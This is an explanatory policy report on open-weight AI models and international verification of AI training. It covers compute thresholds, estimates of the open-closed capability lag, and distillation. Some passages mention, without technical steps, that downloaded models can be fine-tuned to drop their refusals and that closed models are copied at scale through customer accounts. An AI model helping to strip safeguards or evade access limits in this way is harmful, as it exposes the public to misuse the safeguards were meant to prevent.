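# Open-weight AI models and the value of verifying AI development

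## What verifying AI development means and how open weights bear on it

Development verification means checking that the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models complies with an agreement. The idea comes from arms control. If states agree to limit how capable a model anyone may build, each will want evidence that the others are complying, and researchers have spent several years working out what that evidence could be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight verification proposals. They rely largely on inspectors being able to count the thousands of specialised chips that must run for months to build a leading model.

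A finished model is harder to keep track of because it is a file, and many developers publish theirs for anyone to download. A state that has trained no models can then obtain a capability that the signatories wanted to restrict. How much this matters depends largely on how soon published models catch up with the leading ones, which in turn depends on what developers choose to release.

### Training, weights and running a model

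A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. In pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text (a token) across trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Then, in post-training, developers adjust the weights further by training the model on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or rewarding successful attempts at a task (reinforcement learning). They also train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Post-training used to be a light finishing step, but *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes it as increasingly critical and resource-intensive since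 late 2024.

Inference means running a finished model. The weights stay fixed, and it needs far less hardware than training. One server, or a few for the largest models, can serve a small group of users.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary sums that chips perform. There are two usual ways to estimate the total, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. One starts from the hardware: the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed in actual use, times the hours they ran. The other starts from the model. For a standard design the total is roughly

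C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the same figure. The estimate gets shakier for more complicated architectures.

Who controls a model depends on whether its developer releases the weights. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and customers reach it through a website or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper on auditable training, adds a third tier, open-source models, for which the developer also publishes the training process. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters to scientists because nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without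 its data and code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. It matters less for verification, since a state that wants the capability needs only the weights.

Developers also cannot withdraw published weights once users have copies, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department. The French company Mistral released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it. Customising it takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one.

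Users who can customise an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Developers of closed models filter inputs and outputs and can ban abusive accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that none of these methods gives reliable assurance once the weights are public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious users can fine-tune a model to stop refusing requests or delete the code that blocks harmful uses.

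### What an inspector would check

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. The Prover tries to show that it is complying, and the Verifier examines the evidence. In a treaty between rivals, each state usually plays both roles.

Inspectors focus on chips because they are physical objects from a very narrow supply chain, while data and algorithms take up little space and are easy to copy. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips. They divide the inspector's work into following new chips from the factory to a monitored site, finding chips already at unmonitored sites, and making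 sure that monitored chips are not used for forbidden work.

Verification is weakest at finding hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and knowing the owner does not always reveal where the chips are. Satellite images reliably show data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with no unusual cooling equipment outside.

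Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to find out what they are being used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the Prover confidentially declares the model, data, code and computing time for its training runs. The Verifier then has to establish that the declarations are true, that the declared activities obey the rules, and that there is no undeclared work on known chips or on undeclared clusters. One way to test a declaration is to repeat part of the training and compare the results. However, training is not perfectly repeatable, and *OPEN-1B* points out that existing checks of this type give only a probability that the run happened as declared. That can be good enough for a huge run, but it is poor protection against small runs, which can fall within the margin of error.

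Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Policing smaller activities would mean intruding on ordinary computing, even on consumer hardware. They concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even without running at scale. A downloaded model running on a few servers would therefore fall outside their analysis but could still be dangerous.

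### Compute thresholds in law

An agreement or statute has to say which training runs it covers. Ideally it would cover runs that produce dangerous capabilities, but nobody can test a model before it exists. The size of a run is easier to use, because a developer can estimate it in advance and an inspector can check it against the number of chips used and how long they ran. This is the reason for compute thresholds, which are amounts of training computation above which a rule applies.

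According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. A recital of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and counts pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards the total.

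The United States set its reporting threshold ten times higher. Executive Order 14110, in the Federal Register (2023), required the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, though real clusters run well below their maximum. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, counts later fine-tuning toward the total.

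Federal policy has since moved to a different measure, cyber capability. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The scheme is voluntary and creates no licence. Capability tests have the advantage that their results don't depend on who trained the model, but they require a model to test, so they come late for anyone hoping to prevent its training.

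These laws impose duties on large training runs but do not ban them. Draft international agreements go further, and four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared cap training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, so a cap has to fall over time to keep covering the same danger. A threshold meant to identify the leading models has to rise as ordinary runs grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

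Open weights raise a separate problem that no change to the ceiling on training compute would solve. Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A state bound by a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP could not lawfully train an equivalent model, but its engineers could download Llama without using any training compute. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and is far behind today's frontier, so this example illustrates how a state could get around the ceiling, but not how dangerous that would be.

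### The argument from open weights

The argument that development verification loses value runs as follows, with the evidence that bears on each step.

1. An agreement on AI development verifies who trains. The drafts themselves settle how far this is true. Some also provide for deployment verification, which means checking how trained models are run and used, and to that extent they escape the argument.

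2. Developers publish near-frontier weights soon after closed models reach the same level. The interval is the lag, and benchmark comparisons measure it; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts it at "only several months". Whether it stays short is a matter of company strategy and law, so the record of release decisions counts here as well.

3. Developers can improve weaker models cheaply with the help of stronger ones. The main technique is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Laboratory experiments show how much it transfers and at what cost, and companies' reports of attempts to copy their models show how often people try it. Goemans and colleagues describe a further route that needs no stronger model: spending more computation at inference. With one such method, a Qwen model of only four billion weights performed on par with larger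 reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

4. The dangerous capability survives the transfer. General benchmarks cannot establish this, because a copy may match the original in school mathematics and fall short in virology. The relevant evidence is tests of open-weight models on biological and cyber tasks, preferably after the testers have tried to strip the safeguards. Developers can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, which the *Singapore Consensus* regards as the state of the art for making models resist harmful modification.

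5. So proof that a party has not trained a model is no proof that the party lacks the capability.

A dangerous capability can spread through publication or cheap copying. If a developer publishes a model that already has the capability, nobody needs to distil it. If every leading developer kept its weights secret, others might still copy much of the capability by distilling the models through customer accounts. The argument holds only if at least one of these routes is open and the dangerous part of the capability spreads through it. It does not depend on inspectors making mistakes, because they could account for every chip in a country without learning anything about the files on its servers.

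How damaging the conclusion is depends on how soon open-weight models match closed ones. Suppose a closed model reaches some capability at time t, and an open-weight model reaches it after a lag L. Before t + L, proof that a state has not trained such a model is fair evidence that it lacks the capability, provided it has not stolen the weights or gained access to the closed service. After t + L, the same proof is no longer evidence that the state lacks the capability. If the lag were ten years, the argument would matter little in practice, but if it were a few months, verification could certify only that a state lacks the most recent advances.

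*The Open-Weight Paradox* applies this reasoning to American export controls, which restrict the sale of chips while models trained on them circulate freely. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that the safety measures companies attach to individual models depend largely on closed models keeping a lead over open-weight ones. Readers may want to discount this argument because several of them work at a company that sells closed models, but the dependence exists because nobody can enforce such measures on a downloaded copy.

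### Three purposes of verification

Whether all this defeats an agreement depends on the agreement's purpose. States might want verification to delay a capability's first appearance anywhere, which gives society time to prepare. They might want to keep the capability from governments or groups that do not yet have it. Or they might want assurance that a rival is not secretly ahead. Harack and colleagues compare this last situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain from restraint but neither will risk it without knowing what the other will do.

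Suppose states A and B agree to train no model above a certain size without joint approval. A company in A gets approval, trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and keeps it closed. Eight months later, a company in a third country that never signed the agreement publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. Engineers in B download it, fine-tune away its refusals and run it on a single rack of chips. B now has this ability, even though inspectors correctly report that it has trained nothing above the limit.

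If A's aim was denial, the agreement failed on the day of publication, and better inspections would not have prevented that. If the aim was delay, B's download does not undo any delay the limit achieved, because the capability had already appeared, with approval, eight months earlier. The agreement also still gives A assurance, at least at first, because A can download the same file. A therefore knows the minimum that B can do, and B gains no secret lead from a model that everyone has.

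Open weights can still weaken delay and assurance, but less directly. If B could build on a published model using too few chips for inspectors to notice, it might get ahead unseen, or reach the next dangerous capability sooner than the limit was meant to allow. That further work would have to succeed without being detected, whereas denial fails as soon as B downloads the model.

The opposing view is that verification stays valuable as long as inspectors keep up with the frontier, and that society's defences should deal with the models anyone can already download. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back any fixed capability indefinitely. They suggest using it to oversee models at or near the frontier, so that states can understand the newest capabilities and use them defensively before they spread.

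## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates published in 2026 put open-weight models from about five weeks to ten months behind closed ones. The estimates differ mostly because analysts use different tests. Analysts also use different rules for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up. None of them can test closed models that developers have not released.

### How to compute a lag

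The simplest method compares release dates. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applies it to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests many models and combines the results into one score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Note the day the weights became public, which was 4 November 2026.
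2. Look up the model's score on the index, which was 337.
3. Find the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. This was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September.
4. Count the days between the two releases. There were 64.

After an open-weight model is released, its lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so the average lag over a whole period is longer than the average of release-day lags. No open-weight model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro had appeared by 3 December, when its lag was 93 days. By December the best closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368.

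Raschka's figures go back to 2024 and show no steady trend. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon Ergo 175 days. Ergo, published on 1 December 2026, was the best open-weight model from a US company. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days counting all open-weight models but 177 days counting only US ones, so the short lag depends heavily on what Chinese developers choose to publish.

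Step 3 requires choosing which closed model to compare against, because an open-weight model's score usually falls between those of two closed models. Raschka matches it to the stronger and later one, which gives the shorter lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports both the shorter and the longer lag, and also fits trend lines through the scores of many models. Trend lines are less sensitive to the exact timing of individual releases, but they can hide a real break in the trend.

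These methods all measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. People drafting an agreement would rather know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones, which requires a forecast.

### Averages over many benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it stops being informative once the leading models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI gets round this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places many benchmarks on one scale. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is

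score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability sharply. Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the known scores together, so two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

In October 2025 Epoch AI plotted the best scores over time, both overall and for open-weight models, and measured the distance between the two lines. Open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The average gap in scores was 7 points (interval 0 to 14). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

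Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it identified the best open-weight model and the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. Epoch tested significance by refitting the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

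The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since it counts a model as level even if it loses in nine out of ten resamples. When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points.

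Epoch describes the four-month lag as slightly larger than the earlier one. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the two studies averaged in different ways and four months is well within the October interval. Gaps in points are even harder to compare across editions, since each refit can change old scores. For example, GPT-5 led OpenAI's earlier model o3 by about six points in the October 2025 table but by fewer than three in the May 2026 table.

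Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag using a different kind of test. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's results and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so this gap, 0.8 of a doubling, corresponds to about 4.4 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight counterpart would have a horizon of around seven hours.

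Mozilla advocates open models and calls its computation a simplified reproduction, but its estimate of the lag is close to Epoch's. More surprisingly, it estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If the open and closed growth rates both held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but the curves are fitted to too few models to support that forecast.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the lag is shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight developers took to match the first leading closed model of each era. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, they took 8.5 months to catch up. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus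 4.5 after 4.8 months. The paper concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are weak evidence for a halving, especially since the result depends on which model is taken as the start of an era. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open-weight developers took six months to pass it. The measure also differs from the lag behind the newest closed model, because better closed models come out while others catch up with the era's first model. It is still relevant to verification because it estimates how long a new kind of capability stays with the developers who introduced it.

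All these estimates concern the best open-weight models, which need at least one server to run. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year (listed in its *Open-weight models*). On the Artificial Analysis index in Mozilla's report, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best for a single chip scored 23 below. So a capability reaches governments and companies with modest data centres first, and individuals some months later.

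### Public and private tests

Developers can train for public benchmarks. Sometimes the questions and answers end up in the training data, which is called contamination. More often, developers train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. Both raise the model's score more than its underlying ability. Private benchmarks, whose questions are not published, prevent most contamination and make targeted training harder.

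In a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, the current lag between closed and open models was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The analysts divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and recorded when a closed model and then an open one first reached each step. For example, DeepSeek-R1 passed several steps 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview passed them in September 2024. The lag had been shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, contrary to the trend that Cloutier and colleagues describe.

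The gap measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty installation can lower a model's scores without being noticed. Some closed developers have also had some access to tests that count as private, which could raise their models' scores.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an agency of the US Commerce Department, got a similar result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. It found the model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). Faulty hosting can't easily explain this result, because CAISI ran the model itself and first checked its installation by reproducing a score that DeepSeek had reported.

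CAISI's method resembles Epoch's but works with individual questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on θᵢ − δⱼ. CAISI gave equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

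The two models were close on well-known public tests but further apart on private and semi-private ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 90% against 96% on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a private test in which models translate programs between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5. On the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles, it scored 46% against 79%.

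CAISI calculated that V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts the model further behind the frontier, at about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI committed to its own set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which limits how far the US agency could have tilted them in favor of American models.

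CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, which differs slightly from comparing open models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. That lag is longer than the one Epoch AI found for open-weight models over roughly the same period, probably because the best open-weight model was sometimes American, as Llama 3.1 405B was in 2024. Since then, Chinese companies have published most of the leading open-weight models, so the two comparisons now cover largely the same models.

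Open-weight models also tend to lag further behind on more specialised tests. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that they were about seven months behind closed models at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, and in October that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The longer figures are probably the better guide for verification. A government that downloads a model to do something an agreement restricts will give it unfamiliar work, and private tests resemble that work more closely than benchmarks the model's developer could practise on.

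### Several estimates for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and analysts immediately disagreed about how close it was to the frontier. Because they were assessing the same model, their estimates show how much the method matters. Two of the estimates are commentators' overall judgements. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* puts the gap at three to five months, and thezvi's *On Kimi K3* gives a minimum of four months and a median guess of six.

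| Basis of the estimate | Source | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest closed models | scaling01 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| The same index, trend lines | scaling01 | 2.9 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Raschka | 95 days (3.1 months) |
| Overall judgement | Interconnects | 3–5 months |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest closed models | scaling01 | 4.4–5.3 months |
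| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | scaling01 | 6.1 months |
| Overall judgement | thezvi | at least 4, probably 6 months |

The shortest estimate comes from the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older. scaling01 objects that short coding problems and agent tasks make up 58% of the index, and that its weights ignore how hard each test is. The ECI accounts for difficulty, and on it Kimi K3 scored close to OpenAI models from February and March. Kimi K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

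The choice of starting date makes a smaller difference. scaling01 counts from the announcement on 16 July, while Raschka counts from the release of the weights about a week and a half later. The later date is the right one for anyone worried about downloads.

Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 could outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own set of agent benchmarks, which would mean no lag. But they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, and they warn that developers can raise public scores by building training exercises that mimic the tests. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 came within half a point of the leading closed model on a test of work in a computer terminal, but it was well behind Fable 5 on professional tasks graded by experts.

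A single number for the lag therefore leaves out the differences between abilities. The lag could be close to zero for building websites and over half a year for research mathematics, so an agreement that restricts a specific ability would need to be based on the lag for that ability.

### Unreleased closed models

Every estimate so far measures the lag from the date a closed model became publicly available. Developers have their models before then, sometimes long before. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later.

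A more recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing but withheld from general release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to a version from 24 February. Anthropic's own figures convert to an ECI of about 161 for Mythos Preview, roughly the same as the 160 of Claude Fable 5, which the public could use only from 9 June. If the February version was already that capable, Anthropic had the capability 105 days before the date from which Raschka's method would measure the lag. Amazon Ergo, which matched Fable 5 after 175 days, would then have been 280 days behind, or about nine months.

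Delayed releases can affect the trend in the measured lag as well as its size. If closed developers hold their best models back for longer, the measured lag shrinks even though open-weight developers have become no faster. scaling01 suspects that this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent success, since legal uncertainty over cyber and weapons-related capabilities was leading OpenAI and Anthropic to delay stronger models. Epoch AI also warns that unreleased models may make its four-month estimate too short.

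Whether to measure the lag from the end of training or from public release depends on what an agreement is for. Inspectors who monitor training could learn of a model when its developer finishes it, so they would have more time before open-weight models catch up than the published lags suggest. If the aim is to give society time to prepare, the extra months help only if the developer tells someone outside the company what the model can do, because defenders can't prepare for a capability they don't know about.

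scaling01 used trends as of July 2026 to predict that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, eleven months after its launch. Moonshot's own steeper trend pointed to 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval starting on 7 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November and outscored Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Kimi models tend to do better on that index than on the ECI, so the result doesn't refute the forecast, but the trend for Chinese models overall now looks too slow.

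### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Open-weight developers have also caught up using far less computation. Epoch AI publishes estimates of many models' training compute, each with a confidence label. The table lists some of these estimates alongside the models' ECI scores from May 2026.

| Model | Weights | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
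| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | December 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | open | May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident |

GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and 16 times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2, though both models' scores are within the index's margin of error of GPT-5's. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, so these ratios could be far off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about eight times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, according to firmer estimates. Each open-weight model came out three to six months after the closed one, when its developer could use better algorithms and possibly the outputs of stronger models.

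Readers can check Epoch's estimate of the training compute for Kimi K2.5 with the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its network on any one token, so N counts only the active weights. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the model's predecessor has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active, and that Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports training on about 15 trillion more tokens, which brings the total to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, very close to Epoch's estimate.

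Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were each trained with less compute than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and far less than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 and the revoked US executive order. Only the lowest caps in draft international agreements would have stopped them. Llama 3.1 405B used the most training compute of the four models, well over the European threshold, but it is the weakest, with a score of 128 on the ECI in October 2025.

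Epoch estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 3% below the European threshold. The estimate is not nearly precise enough to show whether the model is above or below the threshold, especially as the EU's total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

Training Kimi K3 almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, gives less than half as many active weights, 49 billion, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. With 104 billion active weights, a training run passes 10²⁵ FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 was trained on nearly that many, and if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on as many tokens as Kimi K2.5, the total would be about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching the American threshold of 10²⁶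 FLOP would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely. The leading open-weight developers have therefore passed the European threshold but probably not the American one.

More efficient training could bring later models of the same ability back under the compute threshold. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as Kimi K2 did. If the estimate that Kimi K3 took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train is right, another 2.5-fold gain would let a company match it with about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

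Runs of this size are also hard for inspectors to find. If an Nvidia H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training, two thousand of them could do all the training computation for Kimi K2.5 in about twelve weeks, not counting earlier experiments. They would draw around 2 megawatts, a fifth of the power at which satellite images reliably reveal a data centre.

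## Experiments and field reports on copying models by distillation

Open-weight developers stay within months of the frontier despite having far less hardware than the leading closed developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Distillation may partly explain how open-weight developers keep up. In experiments, it transfers some abilities cheaply if the learning model is already fairly capable. Closed developers report that Chinese companies have used it on a huge scale, though analysts disagree about how much it helped them.

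### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the stronger model is called the teacher and the model trained on its outputs the student. At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the original method, from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. For a language model, training then minimises the loss

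L = − Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log qₜ(v).

Here pₜ(v) is the probability that the teacher gives to token v at position t, given the text so far, and qₜ(v) is the student's probability for the same token. The inner sum runs over the vocabulary and the outer sum over the positions in the text. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. For example, a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8% after the words "The capital of Australia is", and the student would learn both numbers from that one example.

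Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it writes. They can still train a student with the simpler loss

L = − Σₜ log qₜ(yₜ),

where yₜ is the token that the teacher actually wrote at position t. This is the usual loss for fine-tuning, with the teacher's text as the training data. If the teacher completed the sentence about Australia many times, "Canberra" would appear in about 90% of the completions, and the average of the simpler loss would approach the full one. Text therefore teaches the same thing as the probabilities, but it takes more examples. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" is a better name for this kind of training.

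Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A student trained only on the answers has to learn the steps without examples, so closed developers now hide or summarise the traces, and copiers try to recover them. Copiers can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

### What distillation costs

Interconnects estimates that Moonshot AI and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The estimate assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (one request and its response). Suppose a developer trained a student the size of Kimi K2, with 32 billion active weights, on the full 400 billion tokens. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives

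6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²² FLOP.

Pre-training Kimi K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the distillation would take about 2.6% as much computation, or 1% at the low end of the estimate.

The developer also has to pay for the outputs. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6 was $25 per million output tokens, so 400 billion tokens would cost $10 million. The real price may be much lower. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Chinese customers of unauthorised resellers pay as much as 70 to 90% below official prices.

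The comparison leaves out the student's own pre-training, which distillation on this scale does not replace. But a developer can avoid paying for pre-training by starting with a capable open-weight model, which is free, and then using distillation to improve it at a small fraction of the original cost.

### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), the first careful study of copying from a closed model, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and ability, fine-tuning closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models imitated ChatGPT's confident style but not its accuracy. The paper concluded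 that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

By 2025 the base models were stronger, and developers could train on reasoning traces as well as answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with its DeepSeek-R1 model. The table shows the fine-tuned models' scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, as DeepSeek reported them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

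| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion weights | 55.5% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% |

The last row is the most informative for verification. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight model by large-scale reinforcement learning alone, and it did much worse than the same-sized model trained on the teacher's solutions. Passing on the teacher's way of reasoning took far less computation than finding it. However, DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its full reasoning traces, which customers of a closed model do not get.

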